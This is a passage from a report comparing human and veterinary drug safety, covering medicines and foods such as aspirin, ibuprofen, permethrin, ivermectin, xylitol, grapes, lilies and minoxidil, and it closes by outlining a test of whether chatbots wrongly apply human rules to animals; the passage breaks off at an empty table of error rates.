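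accumulation ratio = 1 / (1 − 2^(−*τ*/*h*))

where *τ* is the time between doses and *h* is the half-life.

| | Half-life | Time between doses | Amount in the body just after a dose, once levels settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 hours | 6 hours | 2.0 doses |
| Dog | 8.6 hours | 6 hours | 2.6 doses |
| Cat | 37.5 hours | 6 hours | 9.5 doses |
| Cat | 37.5 hours | 72 hours | 1.4 doses |

A cat given a tablet every six hours, as on the human schedule, would have 3.4 doses in its body after the fourth tablet and 7 after the twelfth, at the end of the third day. Scaling the tablet down to the cat's weight would not prevent this buildup. One 300 mg tablet is 4.3 mg/kg for a 70 kg person, and a cat given 4.3 mg/kg every six hours would build up to about 41 mg/kg. Vets have used one dose every 72 hours, which gives almost three-quarters of each dose time to leave the body before the next.

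The calculation probably understates the problem, because it assumes a fixed half-life. dvm360's *Toxicity of pain medications (Proceedings)* gives a half-life of 22 to 27 hours in cats at doses of 5 to 12 mg/kg and about 44 hours at 25 mg/kg. The more salicylic acid a cat has in its body, the longer it takes to remove half of it, which may also explain why published half-lives disagree. The same happens in people after an overdose, when the half-life can exceed 20 hours.

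There is good evidence that cats clear aspirin slowly, but less evidence on how much they can safely take. Hovda describes a 72-hour schedule on which the cats with mild side effects received 5 mg or 40 mg each. EMEA's report mentions a study in which cats took 25 mg/kg for four weeks without apparent harm, but EMEA declined to treat that dose as safe because the study was poorly designed. According to dvm360, cats have died from 325 mg, about one ordinary tablet, given twice a day. If a vet has prescribed aspirin every third day, a chatbot would therefore mislead the owner by giving the human dosing interval or by saying that cats must never have aspirin.

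### Ibuprofen and naproxen in dogs

A painkiller with a short half-life can still be harmful. Dogs clear aspirin much faster than cats do, yet in one experiment described by Hovda, half of the dogs given 25 mg/kg of ordinary aspirin every eight hours had damage to the stomach lining after two days. Aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen are nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which block enzymes that make prostaglandins. These chemical signals promote pain and swelling, but they also protect the stomach lining and help keep blood flowing through the kidneys, so NSAIDs can injure the stomach and kidneys.

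Adults can generally take up to 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day without a prescription, which is 17 mg/kg for a 70 kg person. Hovda reports that dogs given between 8 and 16 mg/kg once a day for 30 days developed stomach ulcers or erosions. A daily dose allowed for a person is therefore enough, per kilogram, to damage a dog's stomach. Ibuprofen seems to injure a dog's gut more easily than a person's. Accumulation cannot be the main reason for the damage, because Hovda gives the drug's half-life as about 4.6 hours, so only 3% of a dose would remain after a day.

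Larger single doses affect more organs. For a 10 kg dog, Hovda's figures work out as follows:

| Ibuprofen in one dose | Number of 200 mg tablets for a 10 kg dog | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| 100–125 mg/kg | 5–6 | Vomiting, diarrhoea, abdominal pain |
| 175–300 mg/kg | 9–15 | Kidney failure |
| Above 400 mg/kg | More than 20 | Seizures, coma |
| Above 600 mg/kg | More than 30 | Potentially death |

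Naproxen can cause ulcers, and it also builds up in dogs because they clear it slowly. Human adults commonly take 250 to 500 mg twice a day, or about 4 to 7 mg/kg each time. One 250 mg tablet gives a 20 kg dog 12.5 mg/kg, and Hovda describes dark, bloody faeces, frequent vomiting and abdominal pain after 11.1 mg/kg a day for three days. Just after the third of those daily doses, the dog's body would hold about 27 mg/kg. That is between the roughly 22 mg/kg in the week-long case and the single dose of 35 mg/kg that made another dog vomit blood. The total amount in the body therefore seems to predict danger better than the size of any one dose, though a few case reports cannot establish a threshold.

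Ibuprofen poisons cats at about half the dose that poisons dogs, so a single 200 mg tablet, which is 50 mg/kg for a 4 kg cat, could make a cat ill. Hovda says cats may also be more susceptible than dogs to naproxen, because they are poor at glucuronidation. That is a reasonable inference, but it is not based on a measured toxic dose.

Vets do, however, routinely treat arthritic dogs with carprofen and other NSAIDs that companies have tested in dogs. Advice that warned against these drugs as well as ibuprofen would leave a dog in pain for no reason.

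### Permethrin, which is safe for people and dogs but not for cats

Permethrin kills insects and mites by making their nerves keep firing. It does this by disturbing sodium channels, the gates that let sodium into a nerve cell to produce a signal. *Current Research on the Safety of Pyrethroids Used as Insecticides* attributes permethrin's lower toxicity in people and domestic animals to their less sensitive sodium channels. Doctors prescribe a 5% permethrin cream for scabies, a skin disease caused by burrowing mites. The patient spreads it over the body and washes it off after 8 to 14 hours. People also treat mosquito nets and clothing with permethrin.

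Dog owners apply permethrin as a spot-on, a small tube of liquid emptied onto the skin. *Systemically and cutaneously distributed ectoparasiticides* explains that dogs tolerate it partly because they break it down quickly, while cats lack the glucuronidation enzyme that completes the breakdown. "Lack" is too strong for cats in general, since Court and Greenblatt found two related enzymes at work in their livers, but cats are less able than dogs to complete this step. When permethrin builds up in a cat, it causes tremors, loss of coordination and seizures.

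Permethrin has poisoned many cats. *Current Research on the Safety of Pyrethroids Used as Insecticides* describes 11 cats that received one dose of a dog product containing 45 to 65% permethrin, four of which died. *The Biology and Ecology of Cat Fleas* cites 750 reported cases in Australia over two years, all but one from products labelled for dogs only. These reports show that the products harm cats, but not how often, because nobody counts the cats that receive permethrin and stay well.

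*Treatment of Permethrin Toxicosis in Cats by Intravenous Lipid Emulsion* states that the minimum toxic dose of permethrin for cats is unknown, but that less than 100 mg/kg could be life-threatening. It also states that no one has reported a link between the amount applied and the severity of the illness. One millilitre of a 45% spot-on contains 450 mg, which is 100 mg/kg for a 4.5 kg cat. There is no true antidote, so vets wash the cat, give fluids and control the seizures.

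Human scabies cream is much weaker than spot-ons, but people use much more of it. A 5% cream contains 50 mg of permethrin per gram, so 9 g, less than a third of a 30 g tube, would put the same 450 mg on a cat. Cats also lick their fur and would swallow some of the cream. This is a reason to keep it off cats, but the dose alone doesn't show how often it would kill one, because the great majority of published poisonings involve spot-ons and a cream may pass through the skin at a different rate.

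Permethrin shows that mistakes about one animal can come from knowledge of another, rather than from human medicine. In the Australian cases, owners used products meant for dogs on cats. A chatbot that recommended permethrin for a cat could likewise be repeating advice for dogs, since its training data may well include more flea advice about dogs than about people.

### The acetylation enzyme that dogs lack

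Cats do not clear all drugs slowly. *Comparative Veterinary Psychopharmacology in Dogs and Cats*, a 2026 review, warns against treating weak glucuronidation as a universal reason to lower cats' doses, because many drugs leave the body by other routes. Lefebvre and Reynolds mention bromide, an epilepsy drug that the kidneys remove. Its half-life is shorter in cats (1.6 weeks) than in dogs (5.3 weeks), although cats seem to suffer more side effects from it.

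Dogs have no genes for N-acetyltransferase, the enzyme that attaches acetyl groups to drugs and reverses the formation of para-aminophenol. Lefebvre and Reynolds name hydralazine as one drug that cats clear faster than dogs for this reason. Hydralazine widens the arteries to lower blood pressure and ease the work of a failing heart. If it stays in the body too long, blood pressure can fall dangerously low.

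People differ in how fast they acetylate drugs. Slow acetylators reach higher blood levels of hydralazine from the same tablet, and doctors limit the dose partly because of side effects in this group. Dogs resemble extremely slow acetylators, so vets start with a low dose and raise it while checking the dog's blood pressure.

The evidence that dogs lack the enzyme is stronger than the evidence for how this affects hydralazine treatment. McConkey found no acetylation of para-aminophenol in dog liver. Lefebvre and Reynolds give no clearance figures for hydralazine, rely on a 1990 review, and compare dogs with cats rather than with people. They also say acetylation appears normal in cats, but McConkey found it was low, at least for para-aminophenol. Hydralazine is a subtler test of a chatbot than paracetamol because it can be used in both dogs and cats, and only the dose and monitoring change.

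### ABCB1 in collies and related breeds

Even a drug that the body removes normally can cause harm if too much of it reaches the brain. Ivermectin kills worms and mites by paralysing them. It can also affect nerve receptors in mammals, but these are mostly in the brain, and very little ivermectin normally gets there. When vets began using the drug in the early 1980s, some collies fell into comas after doses that other dogs tolerated well. Vets used the rhyme "White feet, don't treat" to warn of the danger to herding dogs with those markings.

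In 2001 researchers at Washington State University traced the sensitivity to the gene ABCB1, also known as MDR1. The gene codes for P-glycoprotein, a pump in the walls of the brain's blood vessels that pushes ivermectin back into the blood when it enters the vessel wall. The same pump works in the gut wall. Lefebvre and Reynolds suggest that cats absorb more selamectin, a relative of ivermectin, than dogs do because cats may have less P-glycoprotein.

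Affected dogs are missing four letters of DNA from the gene. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so the loss of four shifts every group that follows. The cell soon reaches a false stop signal and leaves the protein unfinished. Dogs that inherit this version from both parents have no working pumps, and those that inherit it from one parent have fewer than normal. Experiments on mice support this explanation. When Dutch scientists disabled the corresponding gene in the 1990s, the mice became about a hundred times as sensitive to ivermectin.

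The pump matters much more at high doses than at low ones. Without it, a larger share of the ivermectin in the blood reaches the brain, but at low doses the amount is still too small to disturb the nerves. The table gives approximate doses in micrograms per kilogram (µg/kg). One milligram is 1,000 micrograms.

| Ivermectin | Dose | Amount for a 25 kg dog |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly tablet to prevent heartworm | 6 µg/kg | 0.15 mg |
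| Tolerated by sensitive collies in safety tests | 60 µg/kg | 1.5 mg |
| Poisoning begins in sensitive collies | About 100 µg/kg | 2.5 mg |
| Usual single dose for a person with scabies | 200 µg/kg | 5 mg |
| Tolerated by dogs with a working pump | 2,000 µg/kg | 50 mg |

A human dose of ivermectin is about twice the level at which a sensitive collie starts to stagger, drool or lose consciousness, and a tenth of what most other dogs can tolerate. But the heartworm tablet is safe for both sensitive collies and other dogs. A chatbot that told every collie owner to avoid ivermectin would put some dogs at risk of heartworm, which can kill them.

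Loperamide, a common human diarrhoea remedy, is an opioid related to morphine. People can buy it without a prescription because the same pump, P-glycoprotein, keeps it out of the brain, so it slows the gut without causing sedation. In a dog without the pump, it reaches the brain and acts like other opioids. Vets have described collies that became heavily sedated after ordinary doses. Loperamide has no widely used low dose for these dogs comparable to the one in the heartworm tablet, so vets choose another treatment.

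The evidence on ivermectin is strong because the genetics, the mouse experiments and the dosing studies all agree. The evidence on loperamide consists of the same mechanism and a few case reports.

Knowing that an animal is a dog is therefore not always enough to choose a safe dose. Most collies and many Australian shepherds carry at least one copy of the faulty gene, but few border collies do. Mixed-breed dogs may carry it without looking like collies. A genetic test can show whether a particular dog has the faulty gene, and a good answer about a high dose of ivermectin would include a request for the result.

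### Prednisone in cats

Prednisone and prednisolone are steroids that reduce inflammation. Prednisone does almost nothing until the liver converts it into prednisolone. Most people convert it efficiently, so doctors treat 5 mg of one as equal to 5 mg of the other. Plumb's (2026), the publisher of a veterinary drug reference, states that cats do not reliably absorb or convert prednisone, so they need prednisolone instead.

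A cat given the wrong drug of the pair may stay ill. If it has asthma, it may go on struggling to breathe while its owner believes it is being treated. The vet might conclude that steroids do not work for this cat, or might raise the dose. Poison-centre records would rarely include such a mistake, because the cat was not poisoned.

Plumb's sells the reference it recommends, and its article cites no experiment on this point. The advice is still standard in feline medicine, with support from small studies that compared blood levels of prednisolone after cats took each drug. Those studies are stronger evidence about blood levels than about how many cats fail to recover, which few researchers have measured.

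Other human drugs can also work poorly in cats. Lefebvre and Reynolds report that dogs absorb about 40% of a swallowed dose of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and cats between 0 and 20%. They also explain that cats make little of a pain-relieving breakdown product of morphine, because it is produced by glucuronidation, the same process whose weakness in cats makes paracetamol so toxic to them. Morphine may therefore be less effective for cats.

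### The human and animal rules compared

The rules for people in the table below are the usual ones for adults. The last column covers the evidence for the animal rule only, and lists evidence of harm separately from evidence about dose where the two differ.

| Medicine and animal | Rule for people | Rule for the animal | Evidence for the animal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol, cats | Every 4–6 hours, up to a daily limit | Never | Strong on harm; lowest toxic dose uncertain |
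| Aspirin, cats | At least 4 hours apart, no more than 4 doses a day | Only from a vet, about every 72 hours | Strong on slow clearance; limited on safe doses |
| Ibuprofen, dogs | Up to 1,200 mg a day without a prescription | Avoid; use an NSAID tested in dogs | Strong, from repeated-dose experiments |
| Naproxen, dogs | 250–500 mg twice a day | Avoid; use an NSAID tested in dogs | Good on half-life; case reports on harm |
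| Permethrin, cats | 5% cream for scabies | Keep dog spot-ons and human cream away | Strong for spot-ons; inferred for cream |
| Hydralazine, dogs | Adjust the dose, allowing for slow acetylators | Start low and monitor blood pressure | Good on the enzyme; weak on treatment |
| Ivermectin, dogs with faulty ABCB1 | About 200 µg/kg for scabies | Heartworm dose is safe; avoid high doses | Strong |
| Loperamide, dogs with faulty ABCB1 | Available without a prescription for diarrhoea | Avoid | Clear mechanism; few case reports |
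| Prednisone, cats | Interchangeable with prednisolone | Use prednisolone | Standard advice; small studies |

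## Toxicities in other species, toxic foods, and human warnings that do not apply

Paracetamol poisons cats because one of their liver enzymes does not work, and ivermectin harms some collies because they lack a pump that protects the brain. Other human products harm animals in different ways, such as by triggering the release of a hormone, injuring the kidneys or disrupting gut bacteria. Several are foods, plants or skin creams, but an owner might ask a chatbot about these too. Safety rules for human medicines can also be too strict for animals, because some need a drug that doctors no longer use or a dose far too large for a person.

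### Xylitol and chocolate

Xylitol is a sweetener in sugar-free gum, baked goods, dental products and some liquid medicines. In people, it has little effect on insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so it suits people with diabetes. In dogs, it triggers the release of more insulin than the same dose of glucose would, according to *Stuporous State in a Dog Following Ingestion of Chewing Gum Containing Xylitol*. The dog's blood sugar then drops, which can cause sleepiness, staggering or seizures.

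*Household Food Items Toxic to Dogs and Cats* reports low blood sugar in dogs after as little as 30 mg/kg of xylitol, less than a third of the toxic dose that Hovda gives. At that dose, half a millilitre of the gabapentin liquid, which contains 300 mg of xylitol per millilitre, could harm a 5 kg dog. *Veterinary Compounding* notes that pharmacists can prepare a version without xylitol, so a good answer would warn the owner about the liquid without ruling out gabapentin.

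Some dogs also develop liver failure after eating xylitol, for reasons that remain unclear. Xylitol may use up the liver cells' energy supply, or its breakdown may produce molecules that damage the cells.

Sources disagree about whether xylitol is toxic to other species. *Extraction and Analysis of Xylitol in Sugar-Free Gum Samples by GC-MS* describes it as non-toxic to cats and reports that 20,000 mg/kg kills half of a group of mice. But *Majority of America's Pet Owners Unprepared for Costly Medical Emergencies*, published by the ASPCA, an American animal charity that runs a poison hotline, states that xylitol can cause insulin release in most species. The charity's staff handled more than 10,600 animals exposed to xylitol in 2025, including cats and rabbits, though these animals did not necessarily fall ill.

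Chocolate contains theobromine, a stimulant related to caffeine. Theobromine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that calms the nerves and slows the heart, so a poisoned dog becomes restless, its heart races and it may have seizures. *Scientific Opinion on Flavouring Group Evaluation 49, Revision 1 (FGE.49Rev1)*, a European food-safety assessment, gives the half-life of theobromine in people as 7 to 12 hours. In dogs it is about 17.5 hours, so after a day a dog still has 39% of the dose in its body, while a person has between 9% and 25%.

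That difference is too small to explain the danger by itself, and body size matters more. A 100 g bar of dark chocolate with 500 mg of theobromine gives a 70 kg adult a dose of 7 mg/kg and a 10 kg dog 50 mg/kg. Vets expect mild signs of poisoning in dogs from about 20 mg/kg and heart problems from about 40 mg/kg.

### Grapes and lilies

Grapes, raisins, sultanas and currants can cause kidney failure in dogs, but most dogs that eat them stay well. *A descriptive cohort study of Vitis vinifera fruit* (Downs, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,150 cases reported to Britain's Veterinary Poisons Information Service between 1994 and 2023. The service knew the outcome for only 744 dogs. Of these, 68% showed no signs of illness, 8% had possible kidney damage and 4.6% died. None of the 91 dogs reported only by their owners died.

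Death was rarer in emergency clinics. In *A multicenter, retrospective, cross-sectional analysis of fresh and processed Vitis vinifera (grape)*, Altman, Kamat and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 64 British centres and found 31,425 probable cases in dogs, 0.9% of which ended in death or euthanasia from any cause.

It is unclear whether fresh or dried fruit is more dangerous. Downs and colleagues found that dried fruit more than doubled the odds of possible kidney damage, which is plausible because a gram of raisins comes from several grams of grapes. In the emergency records, however, dogs that had eaten fresh grapes were 3.5 times as likely to die. Vets had treated the dried-fruit cases more intensively, which may have saved some of those dogs. In a test of the search program, about 15% of the consultation notes flagged for fresh grapes had been flagged incorrectly, although Altman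 and colleagues later added a category for unclear cases. Because so few dogs died, a modest number of dogs with unrelated illnesses could account for much of the difference in death rates.

Tartaric acid, which grapes contain in unusually large amounts, is the main suspected cause of grape poisoning in dogs. Altman and colleagues describe a possible mechanism. A transporter called OAT-1 carries the acid into kidney cells, and dogs lack OAT-4, a transporter that could carry it out. In laboratory dishes, a drug that blocks OAT-1 protected dog kidney cells from the acid.

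Old feeding experiments support the idea that tartaric acid makes grapes toxic to dogs, but the harmful doses were higher than some affected dogs seem to have eaten. *Re‐evaluation of l(+)‐tartaric acid (E 334), sodium tartrates (E 335), potassium tartrates* describes one experiment in which dogs developed kidney changes after single doses of 400 mg/kg or more, with only one to four dogs at each dose. If grapes are 1% tartaric acid by weight, a 10 kg dog would have to eat 400 g of them to reach that dose. Yet in the poisons-service data, a quarter of the dogs with possible kidney damage had eaten 100 g of fruit or less, and half weighed more than about 22 kg. Dried fruit contains more acid per gram, and some dogs may be unusually sensitive, but another substance could also be involved.

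Advice on grapes is changing too. Altman and colleagues report that the poisons service recommends treatment after every exposure, while Downs and colleagues cite its February 2026 guidance, which no longer requires treatment for a single grape or raisin. A chatbot trained on older pages might still send every dog that eats one to a clinic.

Lilies are a more urgent danger because a very small amount can destroy a cat's kidneys. *Toxicity of House Plants to Pet Animals* puts the lethal amount at about two leaves or petals and warns that the pollen is also poisonous. True lilies and daylilies cause this kidney damage, while some other plants called lilies, such as the peace lily, mainly irritate the mouth. The kidneys begin to fail within 12 to 30 hours, and the cat may stop producing urine soon afterwards. *Resolution of oligo-anuric acute kidney injury with furosemide administration in a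 cat* cites survival of up to 100% when vets start treatment within 48 hours, so an answer that reassures the owner could kill the cat by delaying treatment.

People have eaten lily bulbs for more than two thousand years, so human experience would not suggest that lilies are poisonous to cats. *Traditional uses, nutritional properties, phytochemical metabolites, pharmacological properties, and potential applications* reports that the official Chinese drug reference lists a daily dose of 6 to 12 g of the dried plant. Dogs that eat lilies get at most a mild stomach upset, according to *Emerging Plant Intoxications in Domestic Animals*. The evidence that lilies kill cats does not depend on identifying the toxin, which is still uncertain. The same review attributes the poisoning to steroidal glycoalkaloids and saponins, but other sources still describe the toxin as unknown. One suggestion is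 that cats lack certain enzymes and so turn a harmless plant compound into a toxic one.

### Creams and lotions on an owner's skin

A pet can swallow a human medicine, such as minoxidil, by licking its owner. People can buy minoxidil without a prescription as a lotion or foam for hair loss, and doctors prescribe it in tablets for severe high blood pressure because it widens blood vessels. In a cat or dog, it can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, a racing heart and fluid in the lungs.

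Tater and colleagues (2021), in *Topical Minoxidil Exposures and Toxicoses in Dogs and Cats*, examined 211 exposures reported to the ASPCA's poison centre. Of the 133 cats, 62 fell ill and eight died, while 25 of the 78 dogs fell ill and none died. Most of the sick dogs had gone through the rubbish or chewed a container. Most of the sick cats had licked their owner's scalp, touched a pillowcase with the drug on it or been near a spill. One cat needed hospital treatment after licking off a single drop. The lowest calculable dose for a sick animal was 0.79 mg/kg, in a dog. A 4 kg animal would reach that dose with 0.06 ml of a 5% minoxidil lotion, which is about one drop.

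Tater and colleagues suggest that cats are more vulnerable because the body removes minoxidil by glucuronidation, a reaction that works poorly in cats and also fails to clear paracetamol. Cats also sit on the backs of sofas and sleep near people's heads, so they have more chances to lick the drug. The poison-centre data cannot separate these explanations.

Fluorouracil cream treats some skin cancers and precancerous patches by stopping cells from copying their DNA. People normally absorb little of it through the skin, but a dog that chews the tube swallows a large dose, which damages the gut lining and bone marrow and can cause seizures within half an hour. ASPCA's *Five Treatment Elements for Fluorouracil Cream Exposure* gives the lowest lethal dose as 10.3 mg/kg, or about 2 g of a 5% cream for a 10 kg dog.

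Vets nevertheless use fluorouracil to treat cancer in dogs. *Concurrent 5-fluorouracil and carboplatin for the treatment of canine carcinomas* describes 24 dogs that received 150 mg per square metre of body surface along with carboplatin. Only seven had stomach or gut upsets, all mild, but 14 had some bone marrow suppression. A 10 kg dog has about 0.47 square metres of body surface, so its dose would be about 70 mg, or 7 mg/kg. That is not far below the lowest lethal dose, so the treatment requires precise dosing and blood tests.

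Estimates of how many dogs die from fluorouracil poisoning vary widely. FDA's *Fluorouracil Products Used on People's Skin Can Cause Serious Reactions in Pets* (2022) states that every dog in the reports it had received died or was put down. AVMA's *FDA warns that topical drug for humans can be deadly to pets* gives the number as 20 dogs in 14 reports. The ASPCA gives a death rate of about 30% among dogs with signs of poisoning, while Brutlag, in *5-Fluorouracil Toxicity*, cites published death rates of about 60%. People are probably more likely to report a death to a drug regulator than a recovery. In *Successful treatment of a dog with massive 5‐fluorouracil toxicosis* (2013), Friedenberg, Brooks and colleagues describe a dog that survived about 330 mg/kg. A chatbot should therefore treat exposure as an emergency, but not tell the owner that the dog is certain to die.

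A person asking about either product may not mention an animal. Someone who asks how to apply minoxidil might get an answer that is correct for them but leaves their cat in danger.

### Oral antibiotics in rabbits, guinea pigs and hamsters

Some antibiotics that doctors routinely prescribe can kill small herbivores. The drugs suppress the normal gut bacteria, which lets species of *Clostridium* that survive or arrive later multiply and release toxins. The toxins inflame the gut wall and make it leak. The British Small Animal Veterinary Association's *Guidelines for responsible antibiotic use* links the problem to oral penicillins, cephalosporins, erythromycin and lincosamides, the group that includes clindamycin. It lists rabbits, guinea pigs, hamsters, chinchillas and degus as more susceptible than mice, rats and ferrets.

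In *Clostridium difficile-associated cecitis in guinea pigs exposed to penicillin*, Lowe, Fox and Bartlett (1980) traced deaths after penicillin treatment to a bacterial toxin. Penicillin caused fatal bleeding and inflammation of the caecum, a large pouch of the gut, in seven of eight guinea pigs. All seven had a toxin in the caecum that antitoxins neutralised, while untreated animals had none. The researchers then grew *C. difficile* from the dead animals, filtered out the cells and injected the remaining fluid into the caecum of other animals. The fluid produced the same damage. The group was small, but the experiment showed that the toxin alone could cause the injury.

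Hamsters are also very sensitive to some antibiotics. *The state of play of rodent models for the study of Clostridioides* reports that very low doses of ampicillin or clindamycin left them susceptible to *C. difficile* infection for at least four days. Researchers chose these drugs to produce the disease and often added the bacterium themselves, so the experiments do not show how often pet hamsters given these drugs would die.

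The same bacterium is the main cause of antibiotic-related colitis in people (Goodrich, 2026, *Clostridioides difficile Infection in Animals*). A model with human medical knowledge therefore has the right mechanism available, but it may underestimate the risk for a guinea pig because most people take oral penicillins without serious harm. Its veterinary sources may also conflict, since BSAVA describes gerbils as usually fairly resistant, while Goodrich lists antibiotics as a risk factor for them.

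The danger of an antibiotic to rabbits depends on the route as well as the drug. Rabbits tolerate benzylpenicillin by injection. A table from the youth organisation Florida 4-H accepts injected penicillin for rabbits but rates oral penicillin as high-risk. The table also rates enrofloxacin as low-risk, by mouth or by injection. A chatbot that warned rabbit owners against all antibiotics, or all penicillin, could keep a rabbit with a serious infection from getting treatment.

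### Diclofenac and the collapse of South Asia's vultures

Diclofenac is a common human painkiller in the same group as ibuprofen. Farmers in South Asia also used it on cattle and buffalo, and vultures ate the carcasses of animals that died soon after treatment. A small dose causes kidney failure in vultures. Uric acid, which birds excrete instead of urea, then builds up and forms crystals on the internal organs, a condition called visceral gout.

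In *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*, Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues (2004) examined 259 dead white-backed vultures and found visceral gout in 219 of them. They tested the kidneys of a smaller group and found diclofenac in all 25 birds that had died of kidney failure and in none of the 13 that had not. They also tested for heavy metals, pesticides and several viruses, but found nothing that explained the deaths.

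They then fed captive vultures meat from livestock treated with diclofenac. The doses in the table are milligrams of diclofenac per kilogram of vulture.

| Dose from the meat (mg/kg) | Vultures | Deaths from kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 0.005–0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 10 | 10 |

One vulture died after only 0.007 mg/kg of diclofenac. By comparison, the livestock had received 2.5 mg/kg a day, and a 50 mg tablet gives a 70 kg person 0.7 mg/kg. The groups were too small to establish a safe dose, but the drug was present in the wild birds and deaths rose with dose, which is strong evidence that diclofenac was the cause.

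The white-backed vulture was once among the most common birds of prey on the Indian subcontinent. Its numbers fell by more than 95% from the 1990s at Keoladeo National Park in India, and by 34 to 95% between 2000 and 2003 at study sites in Pakistan. *Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines across the Indian subcontinent* (Green, Newton and colleagues, 2004) cites annual declines of 22 to 50% for two vulture species in India and Pakistan over the same years. *Diclofenac poisoning is widespread in declining vulture populations across the Indian subcontinent* (2004) reports diclofenac and gout in a high proportion of vultures found dead or dying across India and Nepal. India, Pakistan and Nepal banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006.

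The cattle themselves tolerated the drug, so advice could be right for the patient and still lead to the death of another animal.

### When the human rule is too strict

Levothyroxine replaces thyroid hormone in people and dogs that produce too little. A typical full replacement dose for an adult is 1.6 micrograms per kilogram (µg/kg) a day, while vets commonly start dogs on 20 µg/kg every 12 hours. The daily ratio is

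(20 × 2) / 1.6 = 25

A 30 kg dog would get 1,200 µg a day and a 70 kg person 112 µg, so the dog gets more than ten times as much hormone despite weighing less than half as much. Even on a once-daily schedule, which some vets use, the dog's dose per kilogram is 12.5 times the person's. Dogs absorb the drug poorly and clear it much faster, with a half-life of less than a day compared with about a week in people.

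A chatbot that checked a dog's thyroid hormone prescription against the human range would mistake the dose for a huge overdose. If the owner then cut the dose to the human level, the dog would probably remain tired and overweight, with thin hair. The evidence for the larger dose is strong because vets routinely confirm it by measuring the hormone in the dog's blood.

Potassium bromide was one of the first effective drugs for human epilepsy, in the nineteenth century. Doctors largely abandoned it when safer drugs appeared, because it builds up in the body and can cause confusion, hallucinations and skin eruptions. Vets still use it for dogs with epilepsy, alone or with phenobarbital. In 2021 the FDA conditionally approved a bromide tablet for dogs, meaning the maker had shown that it was safe and had given reason to expect that it works, but had not yet fully proved this.

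Human experience of bromide is still partly relevant, since dogs can also become drowsy or unsteady on it. Lefebvre and Reynolds give a half-life of 5.3 weeks, so bromide in a dog on a constant dose would take about 21 weeks to reach 94% of its final level. Vets therefore measure the drug in the blood and sometimes give a larger dose at the start. A chatbot that called bromide an obsolete poison might persuade an owner to stop giving it, and the dog's seizures could return. A warning would be more appropriate for a cat, because bromide can cause serious lung inflammation in that species.

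Carprofen, an NSAID that vets often give to arthritic dogs, was briefly sold for human use, but its maker withdrew it for commercial reasons. Dogs commonly get 4.4 mg/kg a day. A model could wrongly advise against it because doctors no longer prescribe it. Controlled trials support its use in dogs, although it can cause stomach ulcers and, rarely, liver damage. A good answer would tell the owner to watch for vomiting, dark faeces or loss of appetite, and not to combine carprofen with another NSAID.

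### Gaps in the poisoning record

Most figures on animal poisoning come from people who called a poison line or visited a clinic. The American Academy of Dermatology (AAD) tells minoxidil users in *Dermatologists caution* that 97.8% of cats and dogs that came into contact with the drug went to hospital. Calafiore (2026) traces that figure in *Pet deaths prompt minoxidil safety alert* to a review of 94 published cases, in which 14.7% of the cats died.

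The review covered 68 cats and 26 dogs, so it seems to have included the 62 cats and 25 dogs that fell ill in the data from Tater and colleagues but not the 124 animals that stayed well. Vets hospitalised 82 of the 87 sick animals. If they hospitalised none of the healthy ones, the hospitalisation rate for all 211 exposures was 39%. Only 6% of the exposed cats died. Even these rates may be too high, because owners may not report a cat that licks a treated scalp and stays well.

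Reported death rates from grape poisoning also depend on which dogs a study includes. Altman and colleagues cite one earlier study in which none of 606 exposed dogs died, and another in which 20 of 43 dogs with kidney injury died. A model that gave either result without describing the dogs studied would badly mislead an owner.

Toxic thresholds are uncertain partly because owners often have to guess how much an animal ate. In the grape data, the reported amounts clustered at round numbers. Among dogs that ate fresh grapes, the group with the smallest reported amounts fell ill most often, probably because some owners had not seen how much their dogs ate. Downs and colleagues also found that the dose per kilogram predicted illness no better than the total amount. Guidelines that allow a certain number of grapes per 5 kg of dog therefore rest on limited evidence.

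Chocolate, grapes, xylitol and lilies appear on many lists of pet poisons, but minoxidil and fluorouracil are less familiar dangers. Tater and colleagues found no warning about pets on minoxidil labels, and the FDA said that doctors and pharmacists might not know how toxic fluorouracil is to animals. A language model may therefore identify the well-known poisons but miss these two drugs.

For many species, there is little evidence on poisoning. Bates, Hovda and Seljetun (2025), in *Emerging challenges in companion animal toxicology*, note that published case studies are relatively scarce even for companion animals. Before 2026, the evidence on grapes in cats consisted mainly of one report of two cats that died and another of 13 exposed cats, none of which developed kidney failure. Altman and colleagues found 1,030 probable cases in cats, 11.8% of which ended in death, but could not confirm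 that grapes were responsible. Oaks and colleagues knew of no earlier reports of diclofenac use in birds, although it was already widely used in livestock. If an owner asks about a drug that nobody has studied in parrots, the correct answer is that no safe dose is known, even if a dose is well established for people, dogs or chickens.

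## How to turn the list of toxicities into a test

To find out whether a model applies human rules to animals, a tester must ask about treatments that are safe for cats and dogs as well as drugs that poison them, and must know the right answer for a person in each case. If the test included only poisonous drugs, a chatbot that called every medicine dangerous would score perfectly, while one that called every medicine safe would fail every question even if it had learned nothing from human medicine.

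### Four kinds of question

Each question describes a treatment and an animal and asks whether the treatment is safe for that animal. A treatment counts as safe if a competent doctor or vet could recommend it for a patient with the relevant condition. A treatment can be safe or unsafe for people, and safe or unsafe for the animal, which makes four combinations.

| | Safe for the animal | Unsafe for the animal |
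|---|---|---|
| Safe for people | Agreement item: permethrin on the skin of a dog | Conflict item: paracetamol for a cat |
| Unsafe for people | Conflict item: levothyroxine at 20 µg/kg every 12 hours for a dog | Agreement item: metoclopramide for a dog with a blocked gut |

Metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug, makes the stomach and upper gut contract, which is dangerous if the gut is blocked. Kartáč and colleagues list this contraindication in dogs among the facts where a model's error could directly harm a patient, and human drug labels carry it too. The levothyroxine dose is normal for a dog with too little thyroid hormone but 25 times the usual full dose for a person.

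Most questions need to specify a dose and a schedule as well as a drug. Aspirin is used in both people and cats, for example, but a dose every six hours is safe only for people. The questions should give doses per kilogram because, as ASPCA's *Not All Pets Are the Same* points out, a whole human tablet can be a massive overdose for a small pet of any species. Some drugs on the list don't fit this design. Prednisone, for example, usually doesn't work in cats but doesn't poison them either, so a tester would have to ask separately whether it works.

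The table below shows the error rates of three very crude models.

| Model | Safe for both | Unsafe for both | Safe only for people | Safe only for the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
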